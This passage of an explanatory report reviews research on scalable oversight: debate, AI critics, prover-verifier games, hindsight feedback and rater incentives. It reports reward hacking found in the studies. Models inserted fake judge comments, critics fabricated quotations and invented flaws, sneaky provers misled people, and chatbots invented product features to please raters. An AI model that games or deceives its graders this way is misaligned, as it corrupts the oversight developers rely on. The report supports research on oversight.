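| Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The three increases after debate were statistically significant. But the debate group started below 50%, so even random answers would have improved its score. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 people, which would give the final score of 57.6% a standard error of about 5 points. That score is therefore only weak evidence that judges did better than chance after the debate.

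Group votes were more accurate than individual judgments, but discussion did not improve accuracy. In a separate condition, people read a debate and then discussed it in small groups. Their accuracy was 52.0% before the debate, 63.0% after it, and 62.2% after the discussion. The increase after the debate was not significant once the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. Discussion lets one person's mistake spread to the others, which voting avoids by keeping the judges' opinions independent.

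Judges' confidence also helped predict whether they were correct. About 61% of people who had read a debate answered correctly, compared with 75% of those who reported at least 85% confidence. Only 28% of judges were that confident, though, so a developer who used only their verdicts would discard most of the labels.

Carro and colleagues assigned the single adviser an answer instead of letting it choose, so their experiment does not show that debate beats open consultancy. Their tests of AI judges suggest that open consultancy would have been hard to beat. Five proprietary models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2, answered 85–93% of the questions correctly before reading any debate. People would have done much better by accepting any of these models' answers than by judging a debate. Accepting a model's answers would not give a developer an independent check, but the gap in accuracy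 shows how much information people failed to get from the debates.

Debate had mixed effects on AI judges, much as two-sided arguments did on users and raters in earlier experiments. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although this drop was not quite statistically significant. The accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

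### When a critic helps an AI judge

Elasky and colleagues studied when a critic is useful. In their experiments, a stronger model wrote a program or solved a visual puzzle, then defended its answer to a weaker AI judge. In the debate condition, another copy of the stronger model acted as critic and could agree with answers it considered correct instead of having to attack them.

With the critic, the judge accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer wrong answers in three of the five pairs of models, without rejecting many more correct ones. The critic made no significant difference in the other two pairs.

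In the successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In one of the unsuccessful pairs, the judge did its own checking in 67–82% of its reviewed correct verdicts when there was no critic, but in only 16–31% when there was one. With a critic, it mostly summarised the two sides' arguments. With only five pairs, the researchers could not separate the effects of these two conditions from differences in the models' general ability.

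The critic's opening statement provided nearly all of the benefit, and further rounds of argument changed few verdicts. On programming tasks, a critic helped the judge more than a second adviser who also defended an answer, so the gain came from having an opponent, not just from extra computation or more text to read.

### Errors that both checks miss

A critic adds most protection when it catches errors that the rater would miss. Suppose a rater misses 30% of errors and a critic misses 20%. If their misses are independent, only 6% of errors get past both. If the rater also misses every error that the critic misses, 20% get through. Between these extremes, with a as the rater's miss rate, b as the critic's, and ρ as the correlation between their misses, the share that passes both is

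ab + ρ√[a(1 − a)b(1 − b)]

A correlation of 0.3 would almost double the share, from 6% to 11.5%.

This calculation assumes that the rater accepts every valid objection. Of every 100 errors, the critic catches 24 that the rater would have missed, if their misses are independent. If the rater dismisses half of those objections, 18% of errors get through instead of 6%. A rater may also take a critic's silence as approval and check less carefully, which makes the two more likely to miss the same errors even if their misses would otherwise have been independent.

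No experiment described here measured whether critics tend to miss the same errors as raters. There is more evidence on whether language models make the same mistakes as each other. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models both answered incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. Models from the same company agreed on errors slightly more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

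Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that allows for the fact that accurate models often agree simply because both are right:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two independent models would agree if they had the same accuracies as the pair being compared. A similarity score of zero means that the pair agrees no more often than expected, and a higher score means that the two models make more similar mistakes. Among 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even though the researchers compared only models from different developers.

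AI judges also gave higher scores to models that made mistakes like their own. Goel and colleagues found this for all nine models they had judge free-text answers without a reference answer, even after controlling for differences in accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, judged 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% versus 41%). These are correlations, so similarity may not have caused the higher scores.

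A critic that would have given the same wrong answer is unlikely to object to it. Suppose a critic, working alone, would correctly answer half of the questions that another model gets wrong. If 60% of its own wrong answers on these questions match the other model's, it would agree with 30% of that model's errors. If it instead chose its wrong answers at random from three wrong options, it would agree with about 17%.

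The overlap is likely to be greater when the critic is a copy of the model it criticises, but a copy can still be useful. The stronger models in Elasky and colleagues' experiments solved 60–74% of the problems themselves and, as critics, correctly classified 76–91% of the answers. They could therefore recognise some errors that they would also have made. When they misclassified an answer, it was usually a wrong one that they endorsed. Debate partly avoids this by making one copy argue against the answer even if it would have endorsed it, although that copy may invent a flaw if it cannot find the real one.

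### Critics that learn to persuade

If developers train a critic on raters' approval, the critic has the same incentive to persuade as the model it checks. A critic rewarded whenever the judge rejects an answer gains as much from an invented flaw as from a real one. If the answering model is right 75% of the time, then three quarters of the time the critic can earn its reward only if the judge rejects a correct answer, and that share grows as the answering model improves.

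Supporters of debate reply that each model's incentives discourage the other from misleading the judge. A real flaw in an answer gives the critic an easy way to win, so the answering model does better by avoiding flaws than by disguising them. In versions with a rebuttal, the answering model can also expose objections that the critic has invented.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this by training a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on mathematics problems. The judge was a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which was not trained. In the comparison run, the judge saw only the solution. In the debate run, it also saw a critique of at most 100 words, written by the solver model acting as critic. The judge voted eight times on each solution. If six votes favoured the solution, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25.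 The researchers used the true answers only to measure the results.

Without a critic, the model's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. The judge became worse at telling correct solutions from wrong ones. The model had learned to write in an authoritative tone, declare problems flawed, and insert comments that appeared to come from the judge. About 90% of its solutions contained these fake comments early in the run.

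With a critic, the accuracy of both the judge's verdicts and the model's solutions held roughly steady for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7%, slightly above the 72.6% reached without a critic and below the 77.3% reached when the model's rewards were based on the true answers. Accuracy also did not collapse after the peak, which matters more than the small gain because a developer without the true answers would not know when to stop training.

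The same paper also gives some support to the objection. In early runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured long text. Kenton and colleagues think that critics will learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. Telling the critic to acknowledge correct solutions made no difference by the end of training, because its reward favoured objecting. Kenton and colleagues also report that Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment in which the solutions became more accurate but the critic learned to mislead the judge with false objections.

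A weaker judge was easier to mislead. When the researchers stopped the judge from reasoning before its verdict and limited it to very short responses, the critic began to fabricate quotations from the solution. Letting the solver reply made the judge more accurate again, even though the solver became more aggressive. By contrast, Elasky and colleagues found that rebuttals added little, perhaps because their critics had not been trained to win and left less to rebut.

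*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) found that more capable judges did better in debates, while more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. Recchia and colleagues caution that the questions did not get harder as the judges improved, so stronger judges may simply have known more of the answers.

Developers could instead reward the critic for leading the judge to the correct verdict. Kenton and colleagues tried this with gold labels, and the critic learned only slowly. When they trained it only to classify solutions as right or wrong, it became accurate, so its difficulty was in convincing the judge. They suggest that the judge changed its verdict too rarely or that its feedback was too noisy. Rewarding correct verdicts removes the incentive to invent flaws, but it requires gold labels, which are scarce on the tasks where developers most need a critic.

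## Can models be trained to give explanations that expose their errors?

Developers can reward a model's explanations for leading the evaluator to the correct verdict, as Kenton and colleagues did with their critic. An explanation of a wrong answer then gets a higher reward if it helps the evaluator reject that answer.

Let v be the probability that the evaluator accepts an answer after reading the explanation. The two rewards are:

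reward for approval = v

reward for a correct verdict = v if the answer is correct, 1 − v if it is wrong

Both favour convincing explanations of correct answers, but they rank explanations of wrong answers in opposite order. In the earlier contract example, the model wrongly answered that the notice period was 30 days. Suppose it could explain this answer either by citing clause 14 as setting a 30-day period or by quoting the clause in full, including the words about late payments. The acceptance rates below are made up.

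| Explanation of the wrong answer | Raters who accept it | Reward for approval | Reward for a correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cites clause 14 for "30 days" | 70% | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Quotes clause 14 in full | 20% | 0.20 | 0.80 |

The second reward also reverses the ranking of the three styles in the worked example, where the persuasive style got the most approval and the candid style the least. At the same 60% accuracy, raters judge correctly 83% of the time with the candid style, 76% with the plain style and 72% with the persuasive style.

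If a model is rewarded for raters' correct verdicts and also chooses the answer, it could give an absurd answer that every rater would reject and receive nearly the full reward. Developers therefore have to reward correct answers as well, or have a separate model explain the answer. They also need gold labels to calculate the reward.

### Prover-verifier games

In a prover-verifier game, a prover model learns to write solutions that a much smaller verifier model can check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tried this in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), using grade-school mathematics problems with known answers. They had found that rewarding a model only for correct answers made its solutions longer and eventually almost unreadable. People with 45 seconds to check each solution became slower and less accurate. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable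 or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) also argues that correct final answers do not ensure checkable reasoning.

Each round of the game has three steps:

1. The verifier sees correct and incorrect solutions to the same problems and learns to give the correct ones higher scores.
2. The prover learns to write solutions that the verifier scores highly. Its instructions assign it one of two roles at random. The "helpful" role calls for correct solutions, and the "sneaky" role calls for wrong ones that look correct.
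3. The researchers add the new solutions to the verifier's training data and start the next round with both models reset to their original state.

The game is meant to produce two properties. Completeness means that the prover's solutions are correct and the verifier accepts them. Soundness means that the verifier rejects every wrong solution, even one from a similar model trying to fool it. Kirchner and colleagues prove that an idealised version of the game has a stable outcome exactly when both properties hold. The proof assumes a prover that could produce any possible output, which no real model can do.

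To test the effect on people, the researchers collected nearly 16,000 judgments from 75 raters, who saw a balanced mix of correct and incorrect solutions and had 45 seconds for each. As the rounds progressed, raters judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, they did about as well as they had with the original model's solutions, although the trained model solved many more problems. The game therefore avoided the loss of legibility that came with training for correct answers alone.

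The trained prover solved about 60% of the problems, compared with 80% for a model trained only to be correct. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a "legibility tax".

They also tried rewarding the prover only for the verifier's score, and so only for approval. In each round, the prover eventually learned to get high scores with wrong solutions, and the researchers stopped the round when the prover's accuracy fell below 20%. The verifier learned from these failures and generally took longer to fool in later rounds, but people did not become significantly better at judging the solutions. The human result comes from a flawed pilot study in which ten raters saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected their judgments.

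The same pilot suggests that the sneaky prover's errors became harder for people to catch. The method therefore also produces a model that is good at misleading people, and Kirchner and colleagues suggest using that model's solutions to train critics.

### What the helpful prover gains from a wrong solution

The helpful prover's reward does not fully match the reward for a correct verdict. The researchers compared each solution's score with the average for solutions to the same problem. A solution that scored above average received a reward equal to the difference if it was correct, and a penalty of the same size if it was wrong. Any solution that scored at or below average received −1, whether it was right or wrong.

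Wrong solutions that scored 2 points above average, 0.3 above and 0.5 below would therefore receive rewards of −2, −0.3 and −1. The most convincing error gets the largest penalty, but the prover would do worse by making an error obvious than by making it mildly convincing. The reward mainly teaches the prover to be correct and clear, while only the verifier learns directly to catch errors.

This may matter little for problems the prover can learn to solve. But on problems that remain too hard for it, the reward does little to train it to show where its solution fails.

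### Separating the solution from the explanation

One way to avoid the legibility tax is to have one model solve the problem and another explain the solution. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) first trained a solver to be correct, then trained a "translator" to rewrite its solutions for a small verifier without changing the answers. The solver answered 57.0% of test problems correctly, and 56.9% of the translated solutions were correct. When they reran the ordinary prover-verifier game with the same small models, accuracy was 22.3%.

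Their rerun differed from the original in several ways, so separation alone may not explain the gap. Kim and Lee note that the ordinary prover also could not reason privately before writing its solution, which may have lowered its accuracy. They did not test whether people found the translated solutions easier to judge.

One of their examples gives a reason to doubt it. In the problem, a library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the task is to find the total. After eight rounds, the translator's solution calculates 126 books for today and then states the correct answer, 168, without showing the addition. The sneaky translator's solution follows the same steps and stops at 126. A hurried person could easily find the wrong solution more coherent. Text that a small verifier gives a high score may still omit a step that a human reader needs.

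Recent reasoning models do not reliably write reasoning that weaker models can use. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, collected about 84,000 chains of thought from 12 open models. They gave small models increasingly long portions of each chain and measured how often they reached the correct answer. GPT-OSS-120B, the most accurate of the 12, ranked eleventh at helping the small models. But Kimi K2 Thinking ranked third for accuracy and first for helpfulness, and the correlation between accuracy and helpfulness was −0.39, so the trade-off between the two is weaker than the paper's summary suggests.

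Roytburg and colleagues also found that scores from open reward models did not track this kind of helpfulness, so training on those scores would probably not improve it. The main measure uses only reasoning that led to correct answers. It helped predict how well weak AI monitors could verify reasoning in mathematics and logic, but was less useful for reasoning that depended on facts.

### Training on simulated human decisions

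A more direct method rewards explanations for their predicted effect on people. In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested it on a task in which people decide whether a person or an AI wrote a short social media post. The human posts came from Reddit before ChatGPT's release and GPT-5.4 wrote the others, so the researchers knew the correct answers.

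The explanations were lists of hints, such as "Look for informal emotive language", and never stated a verdict. The method had three stages:

1. **Collecting decisions.** Volunteers made 21,263 decisions about posts accompanied by hints from leading AI models. They were right only 51.3% of the time, barely better than chance.
2. **Building a simulator.** The researchers trained a small model to predict from a post and its hints how likely people were to call the post AI-written. It predicted 71.0% of individual decisions about new posts correctly, but only 60.8% when it could not see the hints.
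3. **Training the explainer.** For each post, the Qwen 3.6 model wrote eight sets of hints, and training favoured those that the simulator expected to lead people to the truth.

If q is the simulator's estimate of the chance that a person decides correctly, the reward is

r = max(1 + log q, −5)

The reward is about 0.90 when q is 0.9, 0.31 when q is 0.5, and −1.30 when q is 0.1. Explanations that would mislead most people therefore lose much more reward than helpful ones gain. Training also subtracted small penalties from the reward for long explanations and for moving too far from the original model.

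The final experiment randomly assigned 693 people to receive hints from one of four versions of Qwen. The posts were new to both the simulator and the explainer. The table gives people's estimated accuracy, adjusted for differences between participants and between posts.

| How the researchers trained the explainer | All posts | Human-written posts | AI-written posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| On simulated human decisions | 63.7% | 66.6% | 60.7% |
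| On simulated decisions by an AI playing a person | 55.1% | 61.8% | 48.2% |
| To classify posts correctly itself | 54.6% | 61.0% | 48.1% |
| On an AI judge's preferences between explanations | 51.0% | 57.6% | 44.3% |

The last row shows the danger of choosing explanations that merely look good. For 83.6% of AI-written posts, the judge preferred hints that pointed towards a human author. People who then looked for informal or emotional language would have found it and drawn the wrong conclusion.

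The experiment had no group without hints, so it does not show how much the best hints improved judgment. It also differs from ordinary rating, where the evaluator sees an answer and decides whether to accept it.

### Better judgment or better steering

A model rewarded when people reach correct verdicts can earn that reward either by helping them judge for themselves or by steering them towards the verdict it favours. Both raise accuracy when the model is right, but only the first protects an evaluator when the model is wrong.

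Some of Shu and colleagues' results are consistent with steering. In the original data, people correctly identified 65.3% of AI-written posts when the hints pointed to AI authorship, and 37.3% when they pointed to a human author. People's answers often matched the verdict the hints implied, even though the hints never stated one. These figures are correlations, so the posts themselves may account for some of the difference.

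Steering could also account for the overall result. The version of Qwen trained to classify posts was right 85.7% of the time. If an equally accurate explainer wrote hints that implied its verdict, and people followed them 69% of the time, people would be right about 63.7% of the time without learning anything about how to recognise AI writing. On posts that the explainer misjudged, they would be right only 31% of the time.

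This calculation does not prove that the trained explainer worked this way, because its hints may have drawn attention to features that people could weigh for themselves. A direct test for overreliance would measure people's accuracy separately on the cases that the AI gets wrong, as Jain and colleagues' experiments did.

### Rating advice after its consequences

Hindsight feedback changes the point at which raters judge a model's advice. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) addresses the problem that people often rate advice before they know how it will turn out. Their ratings then depend on a prediction, which the paper calls foresight, and the model's words can influence that prediction. Training on these ratings rewards the model for raising people's expectations, whether or not the advice is good.

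If raters see the consequences of a model's advice before rating it, optimistic claims do less to raise its rating. Exposing people to real consequences would often be slow or harmful, so the researchers had an AI model simulate the consequences. This simulator must not treat the advice as evidence of what would happen. For example, if a shop's chatbot falsely claims that a television has 8K resolution, the simulated customer should still discover after buying it that it does not.

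In the main experiments, a chatbot could see the features of three products, while a customer played by an AI model had to ask about them. The customer needed a particular feature and preferred a low price. After deciding what to buy, the customer compared the chatbot's service with another shop's. In the hindsight version, the customer learned whether the purchase had the needed feature before making this comparison.

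Liang and colleagues measured the true value of each purchase. A product without the required feature scored −1, and buying nothing scored 0. The cheapest suitable product scored 1, and more expensive suitable products scored less. They also converted satisfaction ratings to a scale from −1 to 1.

With one training method, the small model Llama 2 7B reached an average satisfaction of 0.97 but a true value of −0.71 when trained on immediate ratings. Training on hindsight ratings instead produced a satisfaction of 0.41 and a true value of 0.18. When the small model simulated the consequences itself, the true value was still positive, at 0.12. The chatbot trained on immediate ratings often invented features, such as 8K resolution for televisions that lacked it.

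A study with 200 people found a similar pattern. Participants chose a product with the help of a chatbot, rated the service from 1 to 5, learned whether their purchase met the requirement, and rated it again.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| First rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Purchases people wanted to return | 64% | 23% |

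A developer who compared first ratings would have seen almost no difference between the chatbots. However, first ratings correlated with true value for the chatbot trained with hindsight, but not significantly for the other. Changing the training reward therefore also made first ratings more informative.

The outcomes shown to raters have to include the information needed to check the chatbot's claims. In one case, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two dishwashers qualified, at $770 and $950, but the chatbot trained with hindsight said that only the $950 one did. The customer bought it and would have found that it had adjustable racks. The simulated outcome included nothing about the other products, so it could not reveal the false claim or the $180 overpayment.

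Hindsight also cannot correct an error that the chatbot and the simulator share. If both treat a useless remedy as effective, the simulated patient recovers and the rater approves the advice. A separate simulator would help only if it did not make the same error.

### Explanations that exploit the simulator

Training with simulated people carries a similar risk, because it finds explanations that work on the simulator but may not work on people. In the second row of the table from Shu and colleagues, an AI model playing a person classified 76.4% of the posts correctly, whereas real people with the same hints classified 51.3% correctly. A simulator trained on the AI's decisions predicted them very well, but the explanations it helped to train worked much less well on people. Testing the simulator against more of the AI's decisions would not have revealed this mismatch.

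The simulator trained on real decisions had a different weakness, because its data covered only people's responses to hints from untrained explainers, and the researchers did not update it as the new explainer's style changed. The gain in the final experiment suggests that the explainer did not seriously exploit this weakness, but longer training could reward unfamiliar wording if the simulator wrongly predicted how people would respond to it. Developers could reduce this risk by collecting new human decisions after each round of training.

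Prover-verifier games include a form of this update, since the verifier learns from solutions that fooled its predecessors. To test the result, Kirchner and colleagues trained new provers to attack verifiers from different rounds. After the first round, verifiers about a hundredth of the prover's size withstood all the attacks, while those a thousandth of its size remained vulnerable for several more rounds. The attacks lasted up to 8,000 training steps, so a longer or different attack might still succeed.

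A stronger verifier does not always improve the game. A verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool over successive rounds, possibly because the sneaky prover could predict its mistakes. Training became unstable when the verifier was a ten-thousandth of the prover's size. The researchers did not tune every setting, so they could not be sure that size was the cause.

### Tasks without gold labels

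Developers most need help on tasks where nobody can easily provide the correct answer. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) gives the example of training a model to work out from hundreds of pages of records which laws a company has broken. Debate can reward models without gold labels, but the paper objects that it assumes one of the models will argue for the correct answer. The paper instead uses interactive proofs, in which a model has to convince a verifier of a claim by answering the verifier's questions.

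Prover-verifier games and training on simulated decisions both need gold labels, so they can help with unlabelled tasks only if the habits a model learns on labelled tasks carry over. Kirchner and colleagues hope that training on varied subjects would make this happen, but they used a single set of problems and did not test the idea. Shu and colleagues tested on new posts, but the source and the task were the same.

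Liang and colleagues provide some evidence that honesty learned on one task can carry over to others. They trained Llama 3 8B only on the shopping task, then tested it on questions designed to reveal false or invented statements. On one set of tests, its average accuracy rose from 0.44 to 0.50 after training with hindsight ratings and was 0.43 after training with immediate ratings. These tests measured the model's truthfulness but not whether its explanations helped people catch its remaining errors.

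Hindsight feedback can still depend on knowing the correct answer. In the shopping experiments, a list of product features determined whether a purchase was suitable. A buyer can discover bad advice about a television by turning it on, but a mistaken reading of a company's records may have no visible consequence for years. To simulate that consequence, the simulator would already need to know whether the reading was right.

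Kirchner and colleagues suggest using signals such as consistency and convincingness when labels are missing. But a model can be consistently wrong, and rewarding convincingness would bring back the reward for approval that the method was meant to replace.

Researchers could test whether the training transfers to new subjects by withholding labels they already have. They might train a model to explain mathematics and programming answers, then ask raters to judge its answers to legal questions, using the legal gold labels only to score the raters. If the false approval rate fell without a similar fall in the true approval rate, the training's effect on exposing errors would have carried over to law.

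Developers can also create tasks whose correct answers they know, as Shu and colleagues did by generating half of their posts. For the company records, they could insert a known violation into a clean file and train a model to explain its findings. But planted errors may be easier to expose than errors a model makes on its own. Wen and colleagues saw this difference when they tried an automatic detector on programs.

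## How can developers measure and limit the influence of explanations on ratings?

Developers can measure the influence directly on answers that have gold labels. For each answer, they randomly assign whether the rater sees the model's explanation. They then compare approval rates with and without explanations, separately for wrong and correct answers. If raters chose when to read the explanation, they might read it mainly on hard questions, and the comparison would mix the effect of the explanation with the difficulty of the question.

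Suppose the test includes 400 wrong answers. Raters see 200 of them with explanations and approve 96 (48%). They see the other 200 without explanations and approve 60 (30%). The explanations therefore raised the false approval rate by about 18 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9 to 27 points.

The developer also needs to measure how explanations affect ratings of correct answers. If explanations left the true approval rate at 80%, the incentive to be correct (h − f) would fall from 50 points to 32. If they raised it to 95%, the incentive would fall only to 47 points, and many correct answers would lose approval if the developer hid the explanations.

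Two raters can judge each answer, one with the explanation and one without, so that differences in difficulty cancel out. Suppose 200 wrong answers receive two judgments each, with the same approval rates as before, and both raters approve 48 of the answers. The margin of error falls from 9.4 points to 7.2. Each rater should judge some answers with explanations and others without, or a few lenient raters could distort one side of the comparison.

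Results from an AI judge cannot replace the test on people, who may respond to different things.

### Detecting growth between versions

An 18-point effect shows that raters rely on explanations. A feedback loop also requires the effect to grow from one model version to the next.

Suppose raters approve 60% of the next version's wrong answers with explanations and 30% without, again with 200 answers in each group. The effect appears to have grown from 18 points to 30, but this 12-point increase has a margin of error of about 13 points because it combines the sampling errors of four approval rates. The true change could therefore be zero.

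To have an 80% chance of detecting a 12-point increase, the developer would need about 500 wrong answers in each of the four groups. Detecting a 5-point increase would take about 2,900 in each. Testing a better model also requires more gold labels, because fewer of its answers are wrong. To find 1,000 wrong answers from a model that is right 90% of the time, a developer has to obtain gold labels for about 10,000 answers.

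The effect can also appear to grow when a model becomes more accurate, because its remaining wrong answers may be on harder questions, where raters depend more on the explanation. Comparing only questions that both versions got wrong, as Wen and colleagues did, reduces this problem. The raters may also have become easier to influence. To check, the developer can mix saved answers from the old version into the new test, without telling raters which version wrote them, and see whether the old version's explanations have a larger effect than they did before.

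### Why ordinary quality checks can miss the problem

Instead of running this test, a developer might ask raters to justify their choices, or measure how well a reward model predicts ratings it was not trained on. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) gives reasons to doubt both checks. The paper studies choice blindness, in which people fail to notice when someone has replaced their choice with another.

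Fifty crowdworkers each picked the better response in 20 pairs of chatbot responses. They then explained some of their choices on a separate page that showed only one response. For four of the pairs, this page showed the response the person had rejected and described it as the one they had picked.

Participants did not report the swap in 91% of the 200 cases, and 39 of the 50 participants reported none of their four swaps. In one case, a participant chose an account of why people call Lucifer the "morning star". The page then showed the other response instead, which called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate. Justifications for undetected swaps were as long as those for responses participants had actually chosen, and took about as much time to write.

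The 91% may overstate how many people noticed nothing. Wu counted a swap as detected only if the person wrote that this was not the response they had selected, so criticising the response was not enough. Some justifications described the response the person had originally chosen. Still, a developer who read these justifications would rarely have learned that anything was wrong, so a fluent reason is weak evidence that a rating reflects a considered judgment.

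Wu ran a similar test on 15 AI judges. After a judge chose a response and gave its reasons, the next message calmly referred to the other response as the judge's choice. Nine judges almost always corrected this, and the other six accepted it in 4% to 33% of cases. When the judges had stated only their choice, without reasons, four became significantly more likely to accept the false attribution. For DeepSeek-R1, the rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%.

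Direct disagreement had a much larger effect. When the message correctly stated the judge's choice but said the other response was much better, the median judge switched 91.4% of the time. So an AI judge that can recall its verdict may still reverse it under mild pressure.

Neither experiment tested a model's explanation of its own answer. Wu's third experiment, on reward models, asked what happens when some labels are wrong for any reason. Wu trained two small reward models on about 160,000 pairs of responses after swapping the preferred and rejected labels in a random share of the pairs. Two measures then compared the results on unaltered test pairs:

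- **Pairwise accuracy** is the share of pairs in which the reward model scores the preferred response higher.
- **Reward margin** is the average amount by which the preferred response's score exceeds the other's.

Swapping 10% of the labels lowered pairwise accuracy by only 0.9 points, although the smaller reward model changed which response it favoured in about 11% of the test pairs. Most of these changes cancelled out because some fixed mistakes and others introduced new ones. The smaller model's reward margin halved when about 16% of the labels were swapped, and the larger model's halved at about 33%.

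A smaller margin is not always harmful. Halving every reward would have the same effect on training as doubling β in the earlier formula, which restrains training more but does not change its direction. The changed preferences are more worrying. When 30% of the labels were swapped, the correlation between the smaller model's scores and length also rose from 0.16 to 0.29. Reward models trained on poor labels may therefore favour longer explanations even if raters do not.

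Errors on close comparisons damaged the reward signal most. When Wu swapped the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins, the signal almost disappeared, but swapping the 30% with the largest margins left most of it intact. Explanations may do similar damage if they mainly change verdicts that raters are unsure about.

Random swaps are easier to detect than the influence of explanations, because the swaps in Wu's experiment didn't affect the test labels. A developer's test labels often come from raters who saw the same kind of explanations as those who produced the training labels. Suppose raters prefer a persuasive wrong answer to a plain correct one 70% of the time. On these pairs, a reward model that always chooses the persuasive answer will match 70% of the test ratings but none of the gold labels. Agreement among raters is no better as a check, because GPT-4's suggestions made the workers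 in Schroeder and colleagues' experiment agree with each other more often.

### Recording a judgment first

Raters can record their own verdict before they see any AI output. *WhoSaidIt* (Gao, Monroe and colleagues, 2026) describes such a procedure at Duolingo, a language-learning company. Annotators labelled short sentences in 11 languages for what each one revealed about the speaker, such as whether the speaker was a child or a vegetarian. They did this before anyone considered the language model's labels, partly out of concern about the shift that Schroeder and colleagues had measured.

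The model still influenced the work in two ways. The team used the model's disagreements with older labels to choose which sentences to relabel, taking about two disagreements for every agreement. The model had also helped draft the guidelines by identifying recurring patterns in examples, which experts then reviewed. An annotator who has not seen the model's labels may therefore still apply a rule the model suggested.

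Gao and colleagues present judging first as a precaution and do not estimate how much it improved the labels. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) had earlier tested three ways to make people think harder about an AI's suggestion, one of which was making them decide before they saw it. As a group, these methods reduced overreliance compared with simply showing explanations, but people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most. A developer who chose a rating form by how much raters liked it might therefore reject an effective one.

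Recording a judgment before reading the model's answer protects raters less when they know little about the subject. In Recchia and colleagues' second experiment, participants gave their own probabilities before reading GPT-4's answer but still became more confident in its errors after researching them. Everyone judged first, so the results do not show whether participants would have done worse if they had read the answer first.

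The developer also has to decide whether to use the verdict people give before reading the explanation or the one they give after. Training on the first keeps the explanation from influencing the reward, but the second may catch mistakes that the explanation exposes. Comparing the two shows how often explanations change people's minds, and in which direction. The comparison probably understates the full effect, because people who have committed to a verdict may be reluctant to change it. Collecting both verdicts also takes longer, so a fixed budget covers fewer rated answers.

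### Paying raters for correct verdicts

Paying people more for accuracy has had mixed results. It reduced overreliance in the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, but it had no consistent effect on Beck and colleagues' participants and did not stop Jain and colleagues' raters from following the checker's mistakes.

The payment rule can also distort ratings. A developer can pay for correct verdicts only on answers with gold labels, which would normally be mixed in with the others so that raters cannot recognise them. A rater who approves everything earns 80% of the available bonus if 80% of these answers are correct, but only 50% if half are correct.

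A developer might pay more for catching errors, to offset raters' tendency to approve. Let b be the bonus for approving a correct answer and e the bonus for rejecting a wrong one. A rater who wants to maximize the bonus should approve only when the probability that the answer is correct exceeds

e / (b + e)

With equal bonuses, the threshold is 50%. If catching an error pays three times as much, it rises to 75%. The higher threshold makes raters stricter but does not by itself make them better at finding errors, so they will also reject more correct answers.

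Paying raters to agree with one another is cheaper than paying them to match gold labels, because no gold labels are needed. But when the raters have all read the same explanation, following it may be the easiest way to agree. Payments based on gold labels can also become less useful over time if the labeled answers come from an old model, since raters may learn to resist that model's style but still accept the current model's errors.

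### Expert re-rating of a random sample

Experts can re-rate a sample of answers to estimate how many errors the ordinary raters approved. At Duolingo, a senior expert conducted random audits and also reviewed selected cases where the model and the annotator disagreed. Both checks are useful, but reviewing only disagreements would bias the labels, because every correction would move them towards the model's. The expert would also never see mistakes that the model and the annotator shared.

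The sample should include both approved and rejected answers. Re-rating only approved answers shows what share of them are wrong. Calculating the false approval rate also requires knowing how many wrong answers raters rejected.

In the worked example, 20% of approved answers were wrong with the plain style and 29% with the persuasive style. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, experts would need to re-rate about 350 approved answers in each style. If three people each spent 20 minutes reading the source for every answer, that would take about 350 hours per style. A developer could do this for an occasional audit, but not for every rating used to train a reward model.

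Like the raters, the experts should record a verdict before seeing the model's explanation. They should not see the first rater's decision beforehand either.

### Hiding reasoning from graders

Developers can also withhold a model's chain of thought from the automated graders that score its work during training. This can protect the grader from misleading reasoning. It can also help keep the reasoning honest, because training then doesn't directly reward the model for reasoning that looks better to the grader.

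OpenAI has proposed this safeguard for the second purpose. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, sets out early guidelines for the safety documentation OpenAI wants before any further reinforcement learning of its most advanced models. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, one guideline is that automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that models do not learn to evade the monitors that read it.

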